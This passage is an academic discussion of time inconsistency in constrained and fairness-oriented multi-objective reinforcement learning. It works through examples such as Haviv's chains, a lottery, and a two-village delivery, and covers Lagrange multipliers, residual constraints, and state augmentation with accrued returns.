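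The third theorem restores both conditions by replacing the original limit with the residual one. The plan meets the residual limit, and meets it exactly if the Lagrange multiplier is positive. All five conditions then hold at y, so the plan is optimal for the changed problem.

These theorems do not cover Haviv's example. Condition 4 uses a single constant $V^*$ for all chains, but averaging the equation over chain 1 gives $V^* = -0.075\mu$, and averaging it over chain 2 gives $V^* = 10 + 0.075\mu$. The two agree only if $\mu$ is about $-67$, which condition 2 rules out. The residual limit of 0.05 is still correct, because the exchange argument does not use $\mu$.

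A penalty also works in the example if the gain is allowed to differ between chains. Suppose we subtract $\mu$ from the agent's reward for each unit of bad share, and the agent maximises this net reward with no limit on the bad share. At x, plan a is worth $5 - 0.125\mu$ and plan b is worth $10 - 0.15\mu$, so a is at least as good when $\mu \ge 200$. At y, action a is worth $10 - 0.05\mu$ and action b is worth $20 - 0.1\mu$, which gives the same threshold. The thresholds agree because the net reward is a single reward, to which Bellman's principle applies.

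The number 200 is also the rate at which the agent's earnings per step rise when the limit is loosened slightly. If the limit at x rose by 0.001, the agent could choose b with probability 0.04 and earn $0.04 \times 5 = 0.2$ more per step, which is 200 per unit of bad share.

An agent that sets its price at 250 and keeps it values a at $-2.5$ and b at $-5$ when it reaches y, so it stays with a. An agent that re-plans at y computes a new price. Even b, which has the higher reward, leaves part of the 0.125 unused there, so the new price is zero and the agent chooses b. The two agents choose differently because the first agent's price reflects the excess in chain 1, while the second agent computes its price from a problem that no longer includes chain 1.

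### Policies that tie at the same price

An agent cannot always follow the best constrained plan by solving the problem once, remembering the price, and afterwards behaving like an agent with a single reward. This works in Haviv's example, but only because the limit exactly equals the bad share of action a. If the limit were 0.13, the best plan at x would choose b with probability 0.2, and the price would be exactly 200. At that price, a and b are both worth zero at y, so an agent that has kept only the price has no reason to choose b with probability 0.2 rather than always or never, and always choosing b would break the limit.

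Szepesvári calls this mistake the scalarisation fallacy. With a fixed Lagrange multiplier, the agent faces an ordinary MDP, and every ordinary MDP has an optimal deterministic policy. If the constrained problem requires randomisation, that deterministic policy cannot solve it. With the right multiplier, the best constrained policy is also optimal in the ordinary MDP, but so are infinitely many others, some of which exceed the limit while others leave part of it unused.

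In the two-state example, the constraint's Lagrange multiplier is 1. Moving out of L earns a reward of 1 and incurs a penalty of 1, so every probability of staying is equally good. The agent always moves if the multiplier is lower and never moves if it is higher, so no multiplier makes the plan's 0.75 the only optimal choice. Yet the constrained problem has only one solution, as *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) confirms for the same process. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) likewise gives a constrained problem in which no weighted sum of the rewards can induce the optimal policy.

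Such ties are normal when a limit binds. A process with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so these can meet only finitely many values of the limit exactly. At any other value, a stationary policy that uses up the limit must randomise.

Szepesvári compares a constrained problem to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each option with probability one third, Alice does equally well on average whatever she plays. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper. She has to choose uniformly too if she wants to leave him nothing to exploit. In the constrained problem, the Lagrange multiplier corresponds to Bob, and the right policy is the one that would remain best if the multiplier could still adjust.

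Szepesvári simulates this with one state and two actions. The first action carries a penalty of 1, and the agent must choose it at least half the time. The Lagrange multiplier for this constraint rises when the agent chooses the action too rarely and falls when it chooses it more often than required. If the policy adapts quickly and the multiplier slowly, the multiplier settles at its correct value, but the policy keeps swinging between always and never choosing the first action. If the policy adapts slowly and the multiplier quickly, the policy settles at choosing the first action half the time.

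An agent that keeps its original Lagrange multiplier on the constraint never has a reason to leave its plan, but it may be indifferent between the plan and some alternatives. If the plan randomises, the agent also has to remember the probabilities.

### Squander or save

In Haviv's example the residual constraint is stricter than the original limit. Chong and colleagues designed the lottery example from the start of this subject, which they call "squander or save", to show that it can also be much looser. They treat the probability of going broke as a share of time in bad states and limit it to 0.3. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, set out the example with these numbers:

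| Lottery result | Choice | Enjoyment | Probability of going broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Squander | 50 | 1 |
| Win | Save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Loss | Buy a yacht | 20 | 0.4 |
| Loss | Do without | 10 | 0.2 |

Let $e$ be the probability of winning. If the ticket holder does without the yacht after a loss, that branch leaves $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$ of the limit unused. The allowed probability of going broke after a win is then

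$$0.3 + \frac{1-e}{e} \times 0.1 = 0.2 + \frac{0.1}{e}.$$

At $e = 0.01$ this limit is 10.2. No probability can exceed 1, so the limit does not restrict her after a win. Even if she is certain to go broke after winning, her overall probability of going broke is only $0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.2 = 0.208$.

Chong and colleagues state that squandering is optimal after a win when $e$ is below $1/11$, but by the formula the allowed probability reaches 1 when $0.1/e = 0.8$, or $e = 1/8$. Their figure corresponds to a residual margin below $-1$. The margin is 0.3 minus the probability of going broke, so it can never fall below $-0.7$, and a residual margin of $-0.7$ already permits any probability of going broke. Squandering is therefore also allowed for values of $e$ between $1/11$ and $1/8$.

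Chow and Pavone use $e = 0.1$, which lies in this gap. They first say, correctly, that the best plan at the start is to squander after a win and do without the yacht after a loss. Later they recompute the optimum with a method that carries the remaining limit forward, and mistakenly report that saving in both cases is best, with an average enjoyment of 12. Squandering after a win gives an overall probability of $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$, which is within the limit, and a higher average enjoyment of $0.1 \times 50 + 0.9 \times 10 = 14$. Carried out correctly, their method would let the winner squander the money, so her later choice would agree with her plan.

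Chong and colleagues say the result occurs because wins are rare, but rarity reduces the benefit of squandering and the risk it adds by the same factor. Squandering adds 20 to enjoyment and 0.95 to the probability of going broke, or about 21 units of enjoyment per unit of risk. The yacht adds 10 to enjoyment and 0.2 to the probability, or 50 per unit of risk, so the risk allowance is worth more after a loss, however rare a win is.

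The ticket holder squanders in the original example only because she must decide about the yacht with certainty. She cannot afford to buy it every time, so part of her allowance is left over for the other branch. If she may toss a weighted coin, the best plan changes, as these figures for $e = 0.01$ show:

| After a win | After a loss | Overall probability of going broke | Average enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
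| Save | No yacht | 0.199 | 10.2 |
| Squander | No yacht | 0.208 | 10.4 |
| Squander | Yacht with probability 0.46 | 0.3 | 15.0 |
| Save | Yacht with probability 0.51 | 0.3 | 15.3 |

The best plan now saves after a win, and the residual limit after a win is 0.05 instead of 10.2. The problem is still time-inconsistent, but re-planning now changes the choice in the opposite direction. The original limit of 0.3 is looser than the residual limit, so a winner who re-plans under it squanders the money with probability 0.26.

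Randomisation removes the extreme case for these numbers but not in general. In the randomised problem, the Lagrange multiplier on the risk limit is 50. If the enjoyment from squandering were above 77.5, it would justify the risk at that multiplier, and the winner would again face certain ruin under the best plan, with the average risk still limited to 0.3.

### Whether the limit may change on the way

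Haviv thinks that an agent at y should choose b, since it can no longer enter chain 1. He accepts that b breaks the limit from x, and concludes that something is wrong with the form of the limit. His view agrees with Shapiro's principle that decisions should not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen. An agent can still carry out a plan that violates the principle, though, and Shapiro more cautiously presents the violation as one more thing to consider when choosing an objective.

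Chong and colleagues first defend the plan. Bellman's principle requires the rest of a plan to be optimal at y, but they ask whether it must be optimal for the same problem. They argue that the process has used part of the limit between x and y, so it is reasonable for less to remain.

The comparison with spending fits Haviv's example poorly because the missing 0.075 comes entirely from chain 1, which the process did not enter. The process passes through no bad states between x and y, and a single step would not affect a long-run average anyway. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) makes the point more generally, for agents that cannot observe the state directly. Even if such an agent knows the expected cost up to some moment, it cannot tell how much more cost it may incur, because that depends on the costs of other branches.

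Showing that the plan is optimal for some later problem also proves little. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) constructs later objectives that make any non-randomised policy time-consistent, provided no other policy uniformly beats it. The residual constraint is less arbitrary than those objectives, because it leaves the rewards alone and changes only one number. But that number still depends on chain 1, and this dependence is what Haviv and Shapiro object to.

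Chong and colleagues concede much of the objection. They grant that a limit arguably should not depend on what happened earlier, and they take the lottery winner's freedom to ruin herself as clear evidence that the form of the constraint is at fault. They propose limiting only the consequences of decisions. At y the agent has no influence over chain 1, so the limit should apply only to chains 2 and 3. Action b then meets the limit and is best from both x and y. Haviv prefers a limit that must hold in every run, but no policy could meet such a limit here, since half of all runs end in chain 1. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) instead limits the expected cost after every history that can occur, with a bound that depends on the current state.

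Leaving out chain 1 removes the reversal but breaks the original limit, because the expected bad share from x rises to 0.15. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the limit. Suppose a company runs a thousand such processes at once and a regulator caps their average bad share at 0.125. About 500 of them end up in chain 1, where they exceed the cap, so the other 500 have to stay at 0.05 to compensate. The managers of those other 500 still have to take chain 1 into account, because if they all switch to b, the company breaks the rule. If the process runs only once and reaches y, no other process has exceeded the cap, so there is nothing to compensate for. By choosing a, the agent then gives up 10 per step only to preserve an average over outcomes that were still possible at x.

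## Nonlinear functions of expected returns

A policy either meets a limit on an average or doesn't, but many other goals vary gradually with the expected returns, so that an extra unit of a return is worth more when that return is low. The main examples are fairness measures, where each return is the benefit to a different person. The sum of the expected returns does not depend on who receives them, so designers who care about fairness use other scalarisations. Max-min takes the smallest expected return. Nash welfare takes the product of the returns or, with the same ranking, the sum of their logarithms. The generalised Gini function sorts the returns from smallest to largest and adds them up with decreasing weights, so the worst-off person counts most.

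Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, set three requirements for such a measure. The score must rise when one person gains and nobody loses. It must also rise when a better-off person transfers to a worse-off person an amount smaller than the gap between them. It must stay the same when people swap returns. The generalised Gini function meets all three requirements. Max-min fails the first, because a gain for anyone but the worst-off leaves the smallest return unchanged.

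Roijers and colleagues define a policy's scalarised value at each state by applying the scalarisation function to the expected returns from that state onwards. If the function is nonlinear, this definition does not guarantee that the ranking of policies at one state agrees with the ranking at the next.

### A delivery to two villages

A truck is about to take supplies to villages A and B. With probability one half, snow blocks a road (state z), and the driver's only option is to bring 10 crates to B. If the road is open (state y), the driver can either bring 10 crates to A or take a longer route and leave 4 in each village. The return vector is therefore (0, 10) in z, and either (10, 0) or (4, 4) in y. The agent planning the trip wants to maximize the smaller of the two expected deliveries.

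Let $p$ be the probability of choosing (10, 0) in y. Before the agent knows about the road, the expected deliveries are

$$\tfrac12\,(4+6p,\; 4-4p) + \tfrac12\,(0,\,10) = (2+3p,\; 7-2p).$$

A receives the smaller delivery when $p < 1$, and both deliveries equal 5 when $p = 1$. The best plan is therefore to choose (10, 0) whenever the road is open, which scores 5.

Suppose the road is open and the agent solves the same problem again. The expected deliveries are $(4+6p,\; 4-4p)$, so B's is now the smaller. The agent chooses (4, 4), which scores 4, whereas the planned choice would score 0. An agent that always re-plans in y has expected deliveries of (2, 7) at the start, which score only 2.

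If the score is the product instead of the minimum, it equals $(2+3p)(7-2p)$ at the start. This increases with $p$ over the whole range, so the plan is again to choose (10, 0), for a score of 25. In y, the score is $(4+6p)(4-4p) = 16 + 8p - 24p^2$, which is highest at $p = 1/6$, so the re-planning agent chooses (10, 0) with probability 1/6. Its expected returns from the start are (2.5, 6.67), with a product of about 16.7.

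*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a family of measures that connects these cases. Each measure sums $v_i^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$ over the expected returns $v_i$, or $\log v_i$ when $\alpha = 1$. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the worse-off. For the delivery problem, these measures give the following results.

| α | Probability of (10, 0) in the original plan | Probability of (10, 0) after re-planning | Expected deliveries from the start when re-planning |
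|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 1 | 1 | (5, 5) |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | (3, 6.33) |
| 1 (Nash welfare) | 1 | 0.17 | (2.5, 6.67) |
| 2 | 1 | 0.08 | (2.25, 6.84) |
| Limit of large α (max-min) | 1 | 0 | (2, 7) |

The original plan is the same in every row and treats the villages equally. The more the measure favours the worse-off, the less equal re-planning makes the expected deliveries, because at the start A is the village at risk of getting too little, while in y it is B.

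### How re-planning changes the weights

If $u$ is smooth, there is a general reason for this. Let $v^*$ be the expected returns of the best plan and $v$ those of any other policy. By tossing a weighted coin at the start, the agent could follow the other policy with a small probability $\varepsilon$, which would move its expected returns to $v^* + \varepsilon(v - v^*)$. The score would change by about

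$$\varepsilon \sum_i w_i\,(v_i - v^*_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{\partial u}{\partial v_i}(v^*).$$

If this sum were positive, the original plan would not be the best. The plan therefore maximises the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i v_i$, with weights equal to the slope of $u$ at the plan's expected returns. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly notes that an ordinary problem with a linear objective can approximate one with a differentiable utility near the current policy.

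A weighted sum of rewards is a single reward, so Bellman's principle applies to it. An agent that keeps the weights $w$ will therefore still find the rest of its plan optimal when it reaches $y$. An agent that re-plans at $y$ takes its weights from the slope of $u$ at the returns it expects from $y$. This is a different point, so the weights usually differ from $w$.

In the product example, the slope of $v_1 v_2$ is $(v_2, v_1)$. The original plan expects (5, 5), so both weights are 5. With these weights, (10, 0) is worth 50 in y and (4, 4) is worth 40, so the plan's choice of (10, 0) is optimal. An agent re-planning in y can't settle on either option alone. If it expects (4, 4), the weights are equal and (10, 0) is worth more, but if it expects (10, 0), the weights are 0 and 10 and (4, 4) is worth more. The agent instead chooses (10, 0) with probability $p = 1/6$. It then expects (5, 3.33),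 the weights are 3.33 and 5, and both options are worth 33.3.

The generalised Gini function is piecewise linear rather than smooth, but its weights also change. Suppose the smaller return has weight 0.7 and the larger one 0.3. At the start, A gets less for every $p$ below 1, so A's deliveries have weight 0.7, and (10, 0) is worth 7 while (4, 4) is worth 4. In y, B gets less as soon as $p$ is above 0, so the weights swap, and (10, 0) is worth 3 while (4, 4) is still worth 4. The agent reverses its choice whenever the weight on the smaller return is above 0.6.

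Siddique and colleagues prove that for concave, piecewise-linear measures of this kind, each fair policy is optimal for some weighted sum. The original plan is therefore always optimal for some weights, but the agent has to know those weights, which depend on where it started.

### Why remembering the past does not help

In y, the agent can recover its original plan by maximising $u\big(\tfrac12 v + (0, 5)\big)$, where $v$ is its expected returns from y onwards. This changed goal corresponds to the residual constraint of the previous section. To use it, the agent must know the probability of reaching y, which is one half, and the contribution of the other branch, which is (0, 5).

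The agent's history does not include the contribution of z. When the agent arrives in y, the truck has delivered nothing, so the accrued return is (0, 0), and adding it to the expected deliveries does not change the re-planned problem.

In a variant without chance, the truck always delivers 5 crates to B first, and the driver then delivers either 5 crates to A or 2 to each village. The totals are (5, 5) or (2, 7), the same as the expected deliveries in the original problem. An agent that re-plans after the first stop and counts the 5 crates already delivered still chooses (5, 5), as planned. In the original problem, however, those 5 crates are an average of 10 in z and 0 in y, and an agent in y can observe only that B received none.

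The probability of an open road also matters, as it does for a residual constraint. If an open road were very unlikely, the weights would depend almost entirely on z, and the plan could prescribe a very unequal delivery in y with little effect on the average.

### Fairness before and after a lottery

Philosophers and economists know the same conflict as one between fair chances and fair outcomes. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, raised it as an objection to utilitarianism. Suppose an official must give something indivisible to one of two equally deserving people. Tossing a coin seems fairer than picking one of them, but on the utilitarian view it is equally good, because one person gets the item either way. The product of the two people's expected benefits agrees with the intuition, since it is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12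 = \tfrac14$ if the official tosses a coin and 0 if she picks someone.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, describes a mother with one treat and two children. She prefers a coin toss to giving the treat to either child outright. Once the coin has landed, the losing child can ask for another toss, since the mother prefers a toss to handing over the treat. If she re-plans after every toss, she never gives the treat to anyone.

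In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a second toss would undo the fairness of the first. If the mother tosses again after heads but not after tails, the child who wins on heads has an overall chance of one quarter and the other child three quarters. This is correct if she gives in to only one of the children. But if she would toss again once, whichever child lost, both still have a chance of one half, so the reply does not explain what is wrong with her second toss. Bradley and Stefánsson's other reason does cover that case. They hold that chances can be valuable in themselves, so going back on the result takes away a benefit she has already given.

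They also describe a case in which the official changes course without tossing again. The official can give the good to Robbie or toss a coin between two other people, in which case the recipient benefits slightly less. Suppose the benefit is 1 for Robbie and 0.9 for the winner of the toss, and the official maximises the sum of the square roots of the expected benefits. The toss gives each of the two people an expected benefit of 0.45, for a score of 1.34, while giving the good to Robbie scores 1. After the toss, the winner would get 0.9 for certain, which scores 0.95, so an official who re-plans gives the good to Robbie.

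*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) looked for such reversals in a laboratory. The introduction describes the task with twenty lottery tickets, one of which wins a prize. Household A already holds the ten red tickets, and the participant divides the ten blue ones between A and household B. Most people give all ten to B, so that both households have an even chance. If they then learn that the winning ticket is blue, most divide the blue tickets equally. A's overall chance is then 75 percent: 50 percent from the red tickets and 25 percent from the reallocation. The task has the same structure as the delivery problem, with a red winning ticket in the role of z.

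This was the most common pattern in the experiment, and it did not fade with experience. Andreoni and colleagues show that a goal of the form $W(\mathbb{E}U_A, \mathbb{E}U_B)$, which scores the households' expected utilities, would produce it, while $\mathbb{E}[W(U_A, U_B)]$ would give no reason to revise. But they doubt that most participants had the first goal, because a person with that goal who foresees the revision should want to prevent it. About 40 percent of participants strictly preferred to commit and about 30 percent preferred to stay flexible, but those who tended to switch were disproportionately in the flexible group. Many participants also chose an equal split when asked in advance what should happen if a blue ticket won. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a rule of dividing equally whatever is still undecided. People who revise their choices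 under that rule are still following it consistently, so the experiment is weaker evidence for nonlinear goals in people than the reversals alone suggest.

Some designers avoid the conflict by rejecting fairness on average as a goal. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares a policy that gives two users returns of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability to one that always gives each user slightly less than 0.5. The geometric mean of the expected returns is higher for the first policy, although one user gets nothing in every run. The paper therefore uses the expected utility of returns, which favours the second policy. The original plan for the truck has the same defect as the first policy, because one village gets nothing whatever the weather.

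### Exploration and imitation

Some objectives depend on the whole occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends on each state and action. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives two examples. An agent can maximise the entropy of its policy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices and is a strictly concave function of the occupancy measure. It can also imitate an expert by minimising a convex function, the divergence between its own occupancy measure and the expert's. Similarly, an exploring agent can maximise the entropy of the time it spends in different states. The possible occupancy measures form a convex set, so standard convex optimisation methods can solve all of these problems.

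Optimal policies for nonlinear functions of expected returns can also be time-inconsistent. Suppose a survey drone's objective is to divide its expected time between two sites as evenly as possible, as measured by entropy. With probability one half, wind confines it to site 1; otherwise it can divide its flight freely. The best plan is to spend the whole flight at site 2 if the weather is calm, which gives each site half of the expected time. If the drone re-plans in calm weather, it divides that flight equally, so site 1 gets three quarters of the expected time overall and the entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.81. A drone whose only objective is to match an expert's average time at each site, half and half, makes the same mistake, even if the expert flew to site 2 on every calm day.

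No fixed reward can replace a nonlinear objective whose only optimum is an even split between two actions, because an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. For the same reason, no fixed penalty can replace a constraint that requires randomisation.

An algorithm can find the right policy by changing the reward as it runs. It treats the problem as a repeated game between the agent and an opponent who sets the reward. In a simple version, the reward in each round is the gradient of the objective at the average returns of all earlier rounds, and the agent responds with the best policy for that reward. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* describes the general approach as a combination of online learning and standard reinforcement learning that solves the problem when the objective is concave and the constraints are convex.

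When the agent solves the delivery problem from y with the product goal and begins with (4, 4), the weights are equal after the first round, so it chooses (10, 0) in the second. The average is then (7, 2) and the weights are 2 and 7, so (4, 4) is better in rounds three to six. After six rounds the agent has chosen (10, 0) once, the average is (5, 3.33), and the two options tie. If the procedure runs from the start instead of from y, (10, 0) is better in every round after the first, and the average approaches (5, 5).

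The solution is the mixture of the policies from all rounds, and the last policy alone may be far from it. The changes in the reward differ from re-planning partway through, because they happen before the agent acts and use the average over every branch, including z.

### Algorithms that plan from the start

FairDICE applies these ideas to learning from a fixed set of recorded runs. It searches for the occupancy measure that maximises $\sum_i u_i(J_i)$ minus a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour, where $J_i$ is the expected return for objective $i$. The occupancy measure must satisfy the balance equations of the process, which contain the starting distribution.

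The algorithm learns a multiplier for each objective along with the policy. Kim and colleagues show that, without the penalty, each multiplier equals the slope $u_i'(J_i)$ at the optimum. When $u_i$ is the logarithm, this slope is $1/J_i$, so an objective with half the return has twice the weight. In the delivery problem, the plan's weights would be 1/5 and 1/5, while an agent re-planning in y would have weights of 1/5 and 3/10.

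Learning the weights first and then maximising the weighted sum is not enough, because several policies may tie, as they can at a fixed Lagrange multiplier in a constrained problem. This happens in the earlier example from *AETDICE*, with a sure (4, 4) and a coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9). In Kim and colleagues' two-step version, the agent gets no reward in the first step and then chooses among (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). The coin toss is best and has expected returns of (5, 5), so the weights are 1/5 each, and the three options have weighted sums of 2, 1.6 and 2. Always choosing (9, 1) therefore has the same weighted sum as the coin toss, but its expected returns are lopsided.

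The penalty in FairDICE removes such ties, so the policy with fixed weights is the same as the fair one. Re-planning may still depart from the plan, even with the original weights, because the penalty is itself a nonlinear function of the occupancy measure.

In a test with four rooms and three goals, FairDICE learned from 300 runs of a policy that moved at random. Maximising the sum of the returns led the agent to the nearest goal, for a total of 0.086 and a fairness index of 0.50, where 1 means equal returns. Maximising Nash welfare made the returns nearly equal, with an index of 0.996, and gave a total of 0.082, about 5 percent lower.

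AETDICE covers a wider class of goals. It applies one function to each run's return, averages the results, and applies a second, concave function to the averages. Adding the accrued return to the state handles the first function, but the second still requires solving for all branches together. Kim and colleagues tested AETDICE on a taxi that serves two groups of passengers. The policy optimized for the utility of expected returns served only one group in each run, and which group it served depended on chance. In one situation halfway through a run, when the taxi had already served the first group three times, this policy kept serving that group, whereas the policy optimized for the expected utility of returns switched to the second.

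Both algorithms plan once, from the starting distribution, and the agent then follows the learned policy. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) also define their problems from a given starting distribution. The fairness such methods achieve is therefore a property of the whole plan. In the two-step example, the first step involves neither chance nor reward, so solving the problem again afterwards gives the same mixture. In the delivery problem, the result would change, because rerunning FairDICE with y as the only starting state and a negligible penalty would return the policy that chooses (10, 0) one time in six.

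## Utility of what actually happens, and why the past then matters

The fair delivery plan treats the villages equally only on average, because in every run one village gets nothing. To make each run fair, an agent can instead maximise the expected utility of returns, $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$. Suppose the utility of a run is the smaller of its two deliveries. If the road is blocked, the utility is 0 whatever the agent plans. If the road is open, (4, 4) gives 4 and (10, 0) gives 0. The agent therefore plans (4, 4) from the start, and re-planning after finding the road open gives the same plan.

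The two plans always agree under this goal, provided the agent counts what it has already collected. Let $h$ be a situation that can occur at step $t$, $\mathbf{R}_h$ the accrued return there, and $\mathbf{G}_h$ the return from $h$ onwards. The plan's value is

$$\sum_h \Pr(h)\;\mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{R}_h + \gamma^t\,\mathbf{G}_h)\mid h\big].$$

Each situation contributes its own term, as with a single summed reward, so by the same argument the best plan has the best continuation in every situation it can reach.

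*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) points out that a nonlinear utility invalidates the usual Bellman equation under this criterion. That equation scores the immediate reward and the future separately and adds the scores, but $u(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})$ generally differs from $u(\mathbf{a})+u(\mathbf{b})$. The argument above avoids this problem by keeping the accrued return inside $u$.

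### A choice that depends on luck

Suppose an agent receives (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, then picks one of the two itself. Its utility is the smaller of its two totals. If it always picks the one it didn't receive, every run ends with (3, 3) and a utility of 3.

Now suppose the agent ignores the past and picks (3, 0) with probability $q$. After receiving (3, 0), it scores 3 with probability $1-q$ and otherwise 0. After receiving (0, 3), it scores 3 with probability $q$. The average is

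$$\tfrac12 \times 3(1-q) + \tfrac12 \times 3q = 1.5,$$

so no choice of $q$ helps. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, use the same example with rewards of 4, where the scores are 4 and 2.

In this example, an agent that maximises the utility of expected returns gains nothing from taking the past into account, because with $q = 0.5$ its expected returns are (3, 3), which already have utility 3. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* gives the general relation that, for a concave $u$, the expected utility of returns never exceeds the utility of expected returns.

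### Putting the accrued return into the state

Picking the opposite is not a stationary policy in the original process, because the state at the second step is the same whatever the agent received. It becomes stationary if we enlarge each state to a pair $(s, \mathbf{R})$, where $\mathbf{R}$ is the return accrued so far. In the enlarged process, the agent's only reward is $u(\mathbf{R})$, received when the run ends. The current pair and the action determine the probabilities of the next pair, so the enlarged process is an ordinary MDP with a scalar reward.

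Bellman's equation therefore holds on the augmented state, and some deterministic policy is optimal. In the two-step example of Kim and colleagues, always taking (4, 4) is optimal.

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, call their version a welfare-augmented MDP. It has a fixed number of steps $T$ and no discounting. The accrued return starts at zero and grows by the reward vector $\mathbf{r}(s,a)$ at each step. Instead of paying everything at the end, the process pays the change in utility at each step:

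$$\tilde r\big((s,\mathbf{R}),a\big) = u\big(\mathbf{R}+\mathbf{r}(s,a)\big) - u(\mathbf{R}).$$

Over a run these payments add up to

$$[u(\mathbf{R}_1)-u(\mathbf{0})] + [u(\mathbf{R}_2)-u(\mathbf{R}_1)] + \dots + [u(\mathbf{R}_T)-u(\mathbf{R}_{T-1})] = u(\mathbf{R}_T)-u(\mathbf{0}),$$

because every intermediate term cancels. The expected total is therefore $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{R}_T)]$ minus a constant, and the policy that maximises one also maximises the other. In the example above, receiving (3, 0) pays nothing, since the smaller total is still 0. Picking (0, 3) next pays 3, and picking (3, 0) pays nothing, so the agent picks the opposite.

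The paper sets out to maximise $u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}_T])$ and rejects expected utility because it "cannot theoretically ensure fairness", but the cancellation in its theorem proves a result about expected utility, $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{R}_T)]$. In the example, an agent that ignores the past and tosses a fair coin earns 1.5 in the augmented process, although the utility of its expected returns is 3. In the delivery problem, the augmented process leads the agent to choose (4, 4) on the open road, which lowers the smaller expected delivery from 5 to 2. Adding the accrued return to the state therefore solves a problem with a different goal and does not remove the time inconsistency of the utility of expected returns.

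The paper's experiments also mix the two criteria. Siddique and colleagues train a network to estimate future rewards in the augmented process and use its estimates to adjust the action probabilities of an existing policy, but they compute the welfare score from the average return vector. In one test with four crops to harvest, the existing policy was trained with the algorithm PPO to maximise the total. It collected 700 units but almost none of the least-harvested crop. The adjustment raised the total to 804 but left that crop at 0.03 units. A policy trained with PPO directly on the generalised Gini function collected only 483 units in total, but 52 of the least-harvested crop. With two other learning algorithms, neither approach brought that crop above 0.25 units.

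### What the larger state costs

Roijers and colleagues warn that enlarging the state in this way can make a problem intractable. If each step adds 0 or 1 to each of two returns, there are up to $101^2 = 10{,}201$ possible pairs of accrued returns after 100 steps, and each original state may need a separate entry for each pair. With four returns, there are more than 100 million possible combinations. Discounting makes this worse because different histories seldom give the same total. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a single reward that is 0 or 1 at each step can produce $2^{20}$, or about a million, different totals in 20 steps.

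With discounting, the best choice also depends on the date. Suppose an agent has accrued (4, 0), its utility is the smaller of its two totals, and its last choice is between (0, 8) and (5, 5). If the rewards count in full, the totals are (4, 8) and (9, 5), so (5, 5) is better. If discounting halves the rewards, the totals are (4, 4) and (6.5, 2.5), so (0, 8) is better. Siddique and colleagues therefore add the current discount $\gamma^t$ to the state as well. For the minimum, and for any other utility that doubles when all returns double, the agent needs only the vector $\mathbf{R}/\gamma^t$, because this ratio determines which continuation ranks highest.

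Some algorithms avoid listing every total. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes one that simulates complete runs, applies the utility to the accrued and future returns together, and uses the result to adjust the policy. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a running total called a "stock" to the state and works with the whole distribution of returns. It gives conditions under which this method can optimise an objective, and its applications include expected utilities.

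Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent whose policy depends on the accrued return has to keep measuring its rewards after deployment, whereas an agent trained on a single reward can follow its finished policy without seeing a reward again. Measuring them is easy in a video game, but a robot that learned to fold clothes with the help of motion-capture cameras may have to work without them.

A learned model that predicts the rewards is not always a good substitute for observing them. Vamplew and Foale extend their example with a safe route that always returns (3, 3). An agent that sees its rewards should take the risky route, adjust its next choice to the outcome, and score 4. If the agent has only a reward model, the model predicts the average, (2, 2), whether the agent received (4, 0) or (0, 4). The agent then chooses wrongly half the time and scores 2 on average. An agent that knows in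 advance that it will not see its rewards should take the safe route and score 3, so the best plan depends on what the agent can observe later.

### Forgetting that looks like inconsistency

An agent may seem to have a time-inconsistent goal when it has just ignored the return it has already collected. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Siddique and colleagues, gives an example. The utility weights the smaller return by 0.8 and the larger by 0.2. The agent has collected (10, 0) and now chooses between (0, 10) and (5, 5), after which the run ends.

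| Option | Score if only the future counts | Final return | Score of the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 2 | (10, 10) | 10 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | (15, 5) | 7 |

An agent that planned ahead would choose (0, 10). If it re-plans with its accrued return reset to zero, it switches to (5, 5) and ends with 7 instead of 10. The reset changes the problem from maximising $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{R}_h+\mathbf{G}_h)]$ to maximising $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G}_h)]$. The agent can correct this mistake by consulting a record of what it has collected.

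We can tell this false inconsistency from the true kind by checking whether the re-planning agent goes back to the plan once it is given its accrued return. Under the utility of expected returns, the truck's agent does not go back, because it lacks the contribution of the blocked road, which is not part of its past.

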